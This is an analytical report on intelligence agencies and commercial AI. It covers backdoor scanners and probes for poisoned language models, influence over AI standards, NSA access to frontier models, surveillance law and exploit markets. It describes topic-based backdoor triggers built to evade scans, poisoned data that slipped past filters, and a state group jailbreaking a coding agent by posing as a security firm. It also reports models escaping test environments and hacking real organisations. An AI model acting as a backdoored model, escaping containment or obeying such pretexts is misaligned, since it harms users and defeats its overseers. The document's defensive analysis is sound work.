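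Microsoft researchers have since developed a scanner for downloadable models, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). It relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. The researchers give a model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it generate text under 510 settings. The model often reproduces its poisoned training data, including the trigger.

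The scanner then collects recurring phrases and puts each one in front of ordinary questions. A trigger tends to make the model ignore the question, give unusually predictable output and depart from its normal answer. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten most suspicious phrases changes the model's behaviour.

Other scanners look for a backdoor in the difference between a fine-tuned model and the original. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) had a language model review a one-page summary of the changes, while *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) used a statistical test. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a scanner that labels model files as backdoored, suspicious or clean.

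| Scanner | Backdoored models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, backdoors with a fixed reply | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, backdoors that write insecure code | 5 of 6 | not given |
| *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, corrected test | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 |
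| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 4 of 5 | 17 of 17 rated suspicious |

These results are promising but rest on small samples. With no false alarms on 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. When backdoors are rare, even a low rate can produce more false alarms than real finds. If one update in 1,000 contains a backdoor, a scanner that catches 40 of 47 backdoored models and wrongly flags 7 of 320 clean ones will raise about 26 false alarms for every backdoor it finds. The scanner that rated every clean file suspicious can't be used to clear a model.

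Changes in how a developer trains a model can also cause a scanner to make errors. Before it was corrected, the statistical test flagged two of six clean models because they had learned more slowly than the others. TrojAI's detectors were similarly sensitive to training settings. The reviewing language model flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored updates when its instructions said that the suspicious change was intended, and a dishonest insider could write such instructions.

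Triggers based on meaning are harder to find than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step of Microsoft's approach on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 samples of the model's writing was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers of this kind when they already knew what the backdoor did, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An agency would have good reason to use a trigger based on meaning, such as the subject of a particular weapons programme, because it would not need to get a special phrase into the target's messages.

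### Watching a model at work

A defender can also watch for a backdoor to activate. Researchers record the numbers a model computes internally on inputs with and without a trigger, then average each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a probe scores each new input by how far its internal numbers lie along it.

In TrojAI's tests on 40 language models, the best probe for each backdoor scored a random triggered input higher than a random normal one 93.5% of the time on average. The figure was 99.8% for backdoors trained with the malicious text right after the trigger, and 86.5% for those trained with the text anywhere later. The researchers had to know the triggers to build these probes.

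Probes can sometimes detect a backdoor without knowledge of its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that scored above 99% on sleeper agents. Some of these probes were built from generic pairs of contrasting prompts that did not contain the trigger. The paper also warns that an attacker who knew about a probe could train a backdoor to evade it, and that the result may not carry over to other models.

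A defender who can spot a trigger may not be able to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, but these features did not always control what the model did next.

Customers of a closed chatbot can't run probes because they can't see its internal numbers. They can only test it from outside, and Lamerton and Roger found that outside testing rarely detected a hidden loyalty unless the testers knew whom the model served. Inspecting the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated 100 conversations from each training set. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the most worrying rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three conversations with that rating was.

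Finding 250 poisoned documents in the training data of a large model would still be much harder. Even the 3.125% share is about 20,000 times the share of poisoned text in the training data of Souly's largest model. Attackers can also disguise the poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned examples got past an AI filter that had been given an exact description of the attack.

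### Who can plant a backdoor, and who can find one?

The developer is in the best position to plant a backdoor. Its staff control the training data, the weights and the serving software, so they can use the methods that Kaneko's proof doesn't rule out. An agency could get the same access by recruiting an employee or breaking into the company. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. They also single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access.

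Outsiders have easier but less effective options. They can poison web pages without access to the company, but the results are uncertain, and somebody may find the pages. Altering a downloadable model is easy, but it affects only the people who use that copy.

The developer is also in the best position to find a backdoor, because it has the training data, the weights and earlier versions of the model to compare. People who download a model get its weights but usually not its training data. A government that distrusts a foreign company rarely has more access than an ordinary customer. The company's assurances can't be relied on if it planted the backdoor, so the government would need its own experts to inspect the data and weights. If they found anything suspicious, they would also have to check the company's explanation of it.

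## Could AI standards be influenced as encryption standards were?

Yes, although an agency would need different methods. AI security standards mostly tell companies what to test, record and disclose, so they offer few places to hide a mathematical backdoor. An agency could still benefit if a standard omitted a test that would expose a flaw it wanted to exploit, or required companies to keep more data. No case of an intelligence agency sabotaging an AI standard has been publicly documented. This is only mildly reassuring, because the main standards are a few years old at most, and Dual_EC_DRBG was a NIST standard for seven years before the 2013 Snowden leaks.

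### Who writes them

GCHQ's defensive arm, the NCSC, helped start the main European standard. In November 2023 it published guidelines for secure AI development with CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned these into a voluntary code of practice, and DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* shows that the department intended from the start to take the code to a global standards body. DSIT consulted the public in summer 2024, and 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, according to its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. NCSC officials also reviewed each draft of the accompanying guide, according to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*.

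The code then went to ETSI, the body whose committee had designed the weak phone cipher GEA-1. ETSI published a first version in April 2025 and adopted a revised one, EN 304 223, that December (ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025)). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption did not make it law, and the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind it. But the standard advises companies to check that their outside AI suppliers follow it, so it could spread through contracts.

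In the United States, the main body is a centre within NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes a plan to write voluntary guidelines that industry can build into standards. One stated aim is "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects such standards to influence government purchasing and bank supervision.

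The NSA has a formal role in NIST's older work on computer security. Under the U.S. Code, the board that reviews NIST's proposed standards for federal systems must include at least one member from the NSA. NIST must also consult the NSA when writing those standards, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. These rules concern federal systems, so they may not cover voluntary advice to AI companies.

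The NSA does write some of that advice, however. In October 2026, the NSA, CAISSI and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling AI incidents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). They followed a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, according to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

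Pressure could come from the White House as well as from intelligence agencies. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that two White House officials now help manage CAISSI and that three senior CAISSI staff would move to the White House.

Two international organisations, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. It wrote ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation. National standards bodies vote on its documents, so an agency could try to influence them through its country's delegation, as the NSA did with the ciphers Simon and Speck.

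China's main committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, also covers AI. Some Chinese standards are mandatory, including one on labelling AI-generated content that took effect in September 2025. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang and Kodama, 2025) recommends that Chinese regulators also require developers to test for catastrophic risks. None of this shows what part Chinese intelligence plays in drafting the standards.

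### Algorithms and checklists

An encryption standard has to be exact, because two devices can communicate only if they do the same arithmetic. A company that followed the Dual_EC_DRBG standard and used its recommended points therefore got the backdoor without making any mistake.

EN 304 223 is much looser. It sets out 13 principles, ranging from staff training to deleting old models, but names no algorithm, test or passing score, so two companies could both comply and have very different security. For example, it requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let customers check that a model file is genuine, but lets them choose the hash function.

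Sabotaging an AI standard is less rewarding than sabotaging an encryption standard. An agency that weakened a requirement could not be sure which companies would do only the minimum. Its rivals could also read the standard and look for the same gap, so a missing requirement rarely gives the agency the NOBUS ("nobody but us") advantage of a secret constant.

Sabotage would also be harder to prove. Researchers could estimate how unlikely it was that GEA-1's weakness had arisen by chance, but nobody can do this for a committee's choice of words. Under ETSI's standard EN 304 223, for example, developers "should" keep a log of changes to system prompts. ETSI uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, so a company can comply without keeping a log. If it kept none, an agency that secretly rewrote its chatbot's prompt would leave less evidence. There is no evidence that an agency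 asked for the weaker word, and the committee may have wanted to spare small companies the work.

AI standards may become more precise. NIST's AI agent initiative promotes open protocols, and in early 2026 the institute asked for comments on a paper about how to verify an agent's identity and whom it acts for. A protocol for this would need ordinary cryptography, which an intelligence agency could try to weaken with the methods used on earlier encryption standards.

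### Where influence could still matter

An intelligence agency's best opportunity is probably to influence what a standard tests for. Suppose a future standard requires developers to scan models for backdoors, but the scan detects only those triggered by fixed phrases. An agency recruits an employee at a company that makes a popular office assistant. The employee plants a backdoor that introduces small errors whenever a user discusses a particular missile programme. The model passes the scan because the trigger is a topic rather than a fixed phrase, and a foreign ministry buys the assistant partly because it is certified.

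The agency's delegate to the standards committee would only have had to argue against testing for triggers based on meaning, and could truthfully say that nobody has a reliable test for them. A rival would also know about the gap, but would need its own insider to exploit it.

A pass mark can have a similar effect. Some of the best detectors in the TrojAI programme did badly on unreliable backdoors. A standard that covered only reliable backdoors would miss one that works one time in ten. Someone who tried the trigger 50 times would have a 99.5% chance of setting off that backdoor at least once.

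A secret threshold is even harder to challenge. Under Executive Order 14409, a classified NSA benchmark already determines which AI models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models."

An agency that wants to collect intelligence could gain more from a logging rule than from a test left out of a standard. EN 304 223 requires companies that run AI systems to log "system and user actions". It does not specify how long they must keep the logs or whether the logs must include the words of a conversation.

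If a later version required a chatbot company to keep full conversations for a year instead of deleting them after 30 days, an agency that broke in once, or served a legal order, would get about 12 times as many days of messages. The rule would have a legitimate purpose, since investigators may need the text to see how a hidden instruction hijacked an agent. Keeping a record of the agent's actions for a year and deleting the conversations sooner would be less risky. Remote access for inspectors would carry a similar risk, because intruders might also find a way to use it.

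**Certified components.** Certification can make a component hard to avoid, as it did with the NSA's recommended points for Dual_EC_DRBG. Under EN 304 223, companies only have to justify using models or components that are poorly documented or secured. A stricter scheme might approve only a few safety filters or serving programs, and a flaw in one of them would then affect many products.

The choice of approved auditors matters for the same reason. The October guidance encourages companies to use independent auditors. According to Johnson, critics already complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on small research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established security firms.

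The October guidance counts only an AI agent's uninstructed actions as "control incidents". A footnote treats actions that result from "an intentionally backdoored model" as instructed, so an event caused primarily by such actions is not a control incident, and nobody has to report it as one.

The distinction is reasonable, because sabotage calls for a different response from an accident, and NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident would probably cover it. But a company has to know the cause of an incident before it can make the distinction, and backdoors are hard to find. One of the ten practices is to notify the government, and a company that reported only control incidents might leave out a backdoor it had found. The footnote is public, and nothing suggests that anyone wrote it to hide sabotage.

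Reporting gaps can arise without an intelligence agency's involvement. On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the break-in during an internal test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for stronger rules on sharing information.

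### Should agencies take part?

Intelligence agencies see attacks that other people don't. The NSA's AI security centre reports that adversaries are already using and testing tools against AI systems, and it offers its knowledge of threats to industry. The agency's work on the tables in DES shows that such knowledge can improve a standard. An agency could pass on warnings without helping to draft the standard, but a committee may struggle to turn a vague warning into a good requirement if none of its members understands the attack.

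Agencies also have to defend their own governments, which buy commercial AI, so they have a reason to want good standards. The NSA called the October guidance "particularly crucial" for people protecting national security systems and the defence industry. This reason is weaker for NIST's general security standards, because the U.S. Code exempts national security systems from them. The NSA could leave a civilian standard weak and set stricter rules for the systems it cares about most.

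The main objection is this conflict of interest, which is worse when an agency hides its role. After the Dual_EC affair, the cryptographer Tanja Lange pointed out that the public had believed NIST developed the generator, when the NSA had (Lange, in *Comments on NISTIR 7977*). She saw the same pattern in an earlier standard for digital signatures, and asked NIST to attribute algorithms correctly. The October guidance does better by naming the NSA as an author, which lets readers take the conflict into account but doesn't remove it.

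Secret reasoning is a harder problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith", and the same seems true of the standards for AI. A defender of the agencies could reply that people can often judge a process requirement on its merits. For example, they can see why a company should log changes to its prompts without reading an intelligence report. But outsiders can't easily judge a threshold or a missing test without knowing which attacks it would let through.

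Standards bodies could sensibly accept secret reasons for adding a protection but not for removing one. Under this rule, they would have accepted the stronger tables in DES and refused the shorter key. But the rule could also let through a requirement to keep longer logs, which looks like an added protection but could give an agency more data to collect.

### Safeguards

Public drafting is the most basic safeguard. NIST finalised new procedures in March 2016, after the Dual_EC affair, but they cover only cryptographic standards. Its AI centre has still asked for public comments on the security of AI agents (ANSI, *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems*, 2026) and on draft advice for measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). NIST also held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and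 published a report on it, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

Comments are of limited use if the standards body doesn't explain its decisions, as in the dispute over post-quantum encryption. It should publish the reason for each requirement and for each proposal it rejects. EN 304 223 gives reasons for only a few of its provisions and doesn't list who proposed them. Readers can compare its versions to see whether a "shall" has become a "should", but they can't tell who wanted the change.

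Contributors should also disclose their employers and anyone else paying for the work. Disclosing employers alone would not have been enough for the Extended Random proposal, because an outside consultant co-wrote it with Defense Department funding.

Open test sets let outsiders look for omissions, but developers can train their models to pass a published test. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's platform uses "exclusive data" to grade models. One compromise is to publish the test method and a hash of the hidden questions, then release the questions when the test is retired. Anyone could then recompute the hash to check that nobody had changed the questions, though a matching hash would not show that the test was thorough.

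A standards body could check a proposed backdoor test by inviting researchers to build backdoored models that pass it. A contest like this, similar to TrojAI's, would help expose gaps in the test, whether an agency caused them or the committee missed them.

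## What access do intelligence agencies have to commercial AI today?

US agencies' access is the best documented. The NSA uses commercial models, tests them, and decides which ones are capable enough at hacking to qualify for a government review before release. US law can also compel companies to hand over some users' messages, and Britain and China have broad powers of their own. There is much less public evidence that agencies exploit the models themselves, and it mostly concerns hackers who trick a model into helping them.

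### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the head of CISA. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls this a significant choice because the job could have gone to a civilian body such as NIST. It also points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify.

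Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which might be companies that run critical infrastructure. Because these partners would also get the model early, the government could have access well over a month before the general public does.

This access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order doesn't define any of these terms, so the details depend on what each developer negotiates. The conditions on use may matter most. A strict agreement could allow officials only to measure a model's hacking ability, while a loose one could let the NSA apply what it learned to its other work.

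The order also doesn't specify what happens to flaws that reviewers find in the models. If NSA testers discover a reliable jailbreak, or a way to make an AI agent send its user's files to a stranger, the order doesn't require them to tell the developer, nor does it specifically allow them to keep the flaw secret or exploit it. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order creates a clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, to coordinate patches for software vulnerabilities, but it doesn't mention flaws in a model's behaviour.

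Two of the order's standard closing provisions favour the NSA. The order does not reduce any agency's existing legal authority, so the NSA keeps its intelligence powers. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that wanted a binding promise would need a separate agreement.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects that companies participating in the review may face probing questions from the government about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to break a system. Red-teaming results would be especially useful to an attacker because they may include attacks that worked. The paper also warns that storing such details in federal systems would make those systems a target, so even a company that trusted the NSA completely would have a reason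 to withhold them.

### The unpublished framework

In early August, officials told a few companies that they would not publish the framework for these reviews, according to Semafor. The framework isn't classified, but an official quoted by The Next Web said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, but companies outside the meetings knew little about what they would be joining.

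According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several offices would take part. It is unclear whether the government would hold a copy of the weights (white-box access) or only send inputs to a model that the company hosted (black-box access). The type of access would largely determine how precisely an agency could prepare attacks.

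The officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. This makes the tests more informative, but any flaw the reviewers kept to themselves would also be more likely to exist in the finished product.

The framework excludes open-weight models, although Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering adding them. The NSA can download these models like anyone else, so the exclusion only denies it early access.

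The government already had a civilian route to unreleased models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release, and that the Commerce Department announced similar testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. NIST's AI centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), handled this testing. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) refers to reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports are right, outsiders lost one of their few ways to see what government testers were finding, just as the NSA took on a larger role.

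### "Access to all the models"

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models". Because he said this publicly and under his own name, it is strong evidence that the agency wants such access, but it is little evidence of how much the agency already has. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that he didn't name the companies involved or the models in use, or say whether any developer had shared an unreleased system.

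In one form of access, the NSA might use a model as an ordinary customer does, through a service the company controls. The company could then log the agency's requests and cut it off. This arrangement would not let the agency see the model's weights or other customers' conversations.

The agency might instead run a copy of the model inside a government environment. That would keep its prompts from the company, which matters a great deal if they describe secret operations. Whether staff could also inspect or copy the weights would depend on the contract and on how the company protected them. The third possibility Defense One describes is access for testing the security of classified networks, with the model attacking the government's own systems.

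A presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, directs national security agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. It also encourages them to buy from several suppliers. Kosiba said that people would continue to check that the NSA's use of AI complied with surveillance law.

### The June export controls

The NSA's own access proved fairly fragile. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before supplying its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. Mythos is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable is a more limited version that Anthropic had just released widely.

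That day, an administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Officials had first asked Anthropic to delay the release, without success. Breaking Defense (2026) identifies the other company as Amazon, citing reports, and notes that the rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not exclude only foreigners, so it switched both models off for every customer. It called the government's action a misunderstanding and said the security concern didn't justify it.

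More than 100 security specialists asked the government to reverse the decision. They wrote that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good at these tasks" and that it was dangerous to deprive defenders of them without a good reason. Fortune (2026) reported that by 27 June the Commerce Department had partly cleared Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The administration later lifted the restrictions that had affected the NSA.

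Some NSA analysts had lost access to Mythos 5 in the meantime. One of the two anonymous sources for Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. An agency with its own stolen or secretly retained copy would not have had this problem, but the episode doesn't rule out such a copy.

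The executive order had disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The letter did not technically contradict this, because the disclaimer applies only to one section of the order and export controls rest on separate law. But a developer deciding whether to join the voluntary review now knew that the government could shut down its product by other means. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made much the same complaint to Semafor, and both seem to have a point.

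### What the NSA has done with Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. Later that month, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was using the model, even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its AI. Several news organisations have since reported the NSA's use of Mythos from their own sources, so that claim is well supported.

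Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the most dramatic claim. He said at a hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director. Warner is a named source with access to secret briefings, but he was giving a secondhand account and mentioned it only briefly.

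An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a milder account, which SecurityWeek published as *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tested the model together and that it identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

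The two accounts differ substantially. Finding a vulnerability may mean only that the model spotted a mistake in some code. To break in, an attacker also has to reach that code, write a working exploit and get past any other defences. Classified networks are usually separate from the internet, so reaching the code may be the hardest step. Testers can skip that step if they already have permission to be on the network.

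The *Economist*'s defence editor separately wrote that a US official had told him that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was a red-team exercise on internal networks. This supports the milder version, but the official may have been the same person who spoke to the Associated Press, and officials have an obvious motive to play down weaknesses in classified systems. The Next Web (2026) points out that nobody has claimed an outside intrusion or the compromise of a real system. Mythos most likely found serious flaws quickly during an authorised test, but how far it got in exploiting them is unknown.

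Reports of offensive use are weaker still. In early June, the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was exploring Mythos for offensive operations, with Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) put the number of engineers at about half a dozen. *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) adds that they were showing officials how to use the model and building custom applications. The agency had reportedly started with its own systems and then looked for flaws in Microsoft's. Both articles relay the newspaper's reporting, so neither independently confirms it. Curry says it was unclear whether the NSA had used Mythos in live operations.

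In August the *New York Times*, as summarised by Defense One, cited current and former officials who said the NSA was experimenting with the technology. They said the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. This makes an offensive purpose more plausible, because a weakness in a foreign military's network is mostly useful to somebody who wants to get into it. It doesn't show that the agency used a flaw Mythos had found to break into anything.

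When Mythos appeared, Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Defense One that there would be "a real equity conversation" about defending American infrastructure against any flaw the government exploited abroad (*Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws*).

### The Super Intelligence Security Center

The NSA's centre for AI security is part of the agency's defensive side. It sits within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies, and its stated purpose is to promote secure AI in national security systems and the defence industry. The NSA lists three tasks for it: to "detect and counter" AI vulnerabilities that affect the United States and its allies, build partnerships with industry and experts, and develop good security practices. The centre aims to protect the whole process of building a model, including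 the training data, training software and finished weights.

Under NSPM-11, the NSA is also to work through the centre with AI companies on the security of their data centres and most advanced technology, which could include sharing information, joint testing and technical help. This is a sensible use of the agency's expertise, since companies facing foreign spies could benefit from advice from people who know how those spies operate.

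The NSA would also learn from this work how a company stores its weights and where its defences are weak. The public description doesn't specify whether the centre may pass such information to the agency's offensive side, or whether "counter" always means telling the developer. The collaboration with the rest of the intelligence community promised in the description could include both warning companies and passing their information to intelligence agencies. No public evidence shows that the centre has misused what companies tell it.

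### Legal powers over AI companies

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the main American power to compel companies to provide foreign intelligence. It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. A court approves the overall rules once a year, and the government then orders companies to provide the messages of the people it targets. Section 702 affects hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, according to the NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026).

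The law covers companies that store or process data for the public, so a chatbot company probably qualifies. If so, an order could cover a foreign diplomat's conversations with an American chatbot, but probably not the model's weights, because they are not anybody's communications. Companies must also give the assistance needed to carry out the collection. That might include building a way to deliver copies of messages, but whether it could include redesigning a product to make it less secure is much less clear.

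Section 702 lapsed at the end of 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it. A month later, lawmakers seemed in no hurry to act, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). Collection can continue because the court had already approved it through March 2027, according to the privacy group EPIC. Companies therefore still have a legal duty to comply, as *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explains. Some lawmakers worried that companies would challenge this duty in court and stop providing data in the meantime, though people on both sides expected such challenges to fail.

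British law is more explicit about requiring companies to change their products. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can, with a judicial commissioner's approval, issue a technical capability notice requiring a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to help with warrants. This can include removing encryption that the operator applied. The definition of an operator is broad and could well include a chatbot company with British users.

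The notice does not itself authorise anyone to read messages. That requires a separate warrant or other authorisation. A warrant for interfering with equipment can cover information other than communications, so it might conceivably cover a model's weights, though that would be unusual. Recipients generally may not reveal that a notice exists. In 2025 Britain reportedly used such a notice to demand access to Apple's encrypted cloud backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. An AI company that promised users encrypted conversations could face a similar demand.

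China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, is the vaguest of the three. It requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep what they learn about it secret. It doesn't list the kinds of data or help that agencies may request, so as written it could cover requests for a chatbot's conversations and weights, and perhaps for a change to the product.

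Lawyers disagree about that last possibility. A legal opinion commissioned by the telecoms company Huawei argued that Chinese law does not allow the state to make manufacturers install backdoors. Critics reply that, whatever the law means, a Chinese company would have little chance of refusing because it could not count on an independent court to protect it. The critics' argument seems the better guide to risk, but it is not evidence that any particular company has received such a request.

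| Legal power | Users' conversations | Model weights | A change to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 (United States) | Probably, for foreigners abroad | Probably not | Help with collection, but a redesign is doubtful |
| Technical capability notice (Britain) | With a separate warrant | Conceivably, with a separate warrant | Yes, to maintain access |
| National Intelligence Law (China) | Probably | Probably | Possibly, but lawyers disagree |

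These powers are much less useful against a model that people run on their own computers. The developer never receives those conversations, so it has nothing to hand over. For example, a Chinese developer's chatbot app may send every message to China, but the developer doesn't receive messages sent to its open-weight model on a European company's servers. The remaining risk is that somebody planted a backdoor in the weights before release.

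### Evidence of exploitation

None of the reports about Mythos describe the NSA altering the model, stealing its weights or reading other customers' conversations. Having Anthropic engineers in the building would help the NSA understand the model, but it wouldn't give the agency access to the company's servers.

There is better evidence that state hackers have jailbroken a commercial model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The hackers got around the model's safety training partly by pretending to work for a real security company that was testing defences. They exploited the product in the sense that they made it do what its owner had forbidden, but the evidence doesn't suggest that they could read other users' conversations. That evidence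 comes mainly from Anthropic, which could see the hackers' accounts but published few technical details that outsiders could check.

The alleged Mythos jailbreak is a rare case where the US government is known to have learned of a flaw in a commercial model before most of the public. Its visible response was to restrict the model. That doesn't rule out secret use of the flaw, but officials drew worldwide attention to it, which they would be unlikely to do if they hoped to keep it available for their own use.

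An American agency that wants a foreigner's conversations with an American chatbot can probably send the company a legal order, so it may have little reason to hack the company. It would need a technical way in if the target used a Chinese service, and Chinese intelligence would usually need one for an American service. A secret vulnerability in an AI company's systems would be most useful in those cases.

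## Who buys and sells vulnerabilities, and what has AI changed?

Technology companies buy software flaws to fix them. Governments, spyware firms and criminals buy them to exploit, and often pay more. In 2026, AI made flaws much easier to find, and software maintainers could not fix them as fast as they were found. There is also a market for flaws in AI systems, but its visible part is small and consists mostly of rewards from AI companies.

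### Buyers and prices

A bug bounty is a reward a company pays to someone who reports a flaw in its product. Apple has paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020. The security company TrendAI runs the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws in other companies' products and reports them to the makers. It also holds hacking contests called Pwn2Own.

Brokers buy exploits and resell them without telling the software's maker. Zerodium was the first to publish price lists, and it sold mainly to intelligence and police agencies in NATO countries, according to ForkLog. Crowdfense, in the United Arab Emirates, now advertises higher prices. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, says it sells only to buyers outside NATO.

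Some firms employ their own researchers instead. Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, develops hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Spyware firms such as Intellexa sell governments a complete system for breaking into phones. Recorded Future's *Intellexa’s Global Corporate Web* reports that these firms still operate despite US sanctions. Criminals also trade exploits on hidden websites, where real exploits are hard to tell from frauds.

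The best product for comparing buyers is a "zero-click chain" for the iPhone. A chain is a series of exploits that gets past one defence after another, and zero-click means the victim doesn't have to do anything. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compiled the contest, Zerodium and Crowdfense prices below. The criminal price is the usual range according to Cyber Security News, and the Operation Zero price comes from SecurityWeek.

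| Buyer | Advertised price | What the buyer does with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Pwn2Own contest | $150,000–250,000 | Reports it to the maker |
| Apple | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses | Fixes it |
| Zerodium (last known list) | $2 million | Sells it to governments |
| Criminal market | $2–5 million | Uses or resells it |
| Crowdfense | $5–7 million | Sells it to institutional clients |
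| Operation Zero | Up to $20 million | Sells it outside NATO |

These are advertised prices, which may differ a lot from what sellers receive. The terms also vary. For example, Apple pays its bonuses only for flaws in test versions of its software or for getting past Lockdown Mode, an extra-secure setting.

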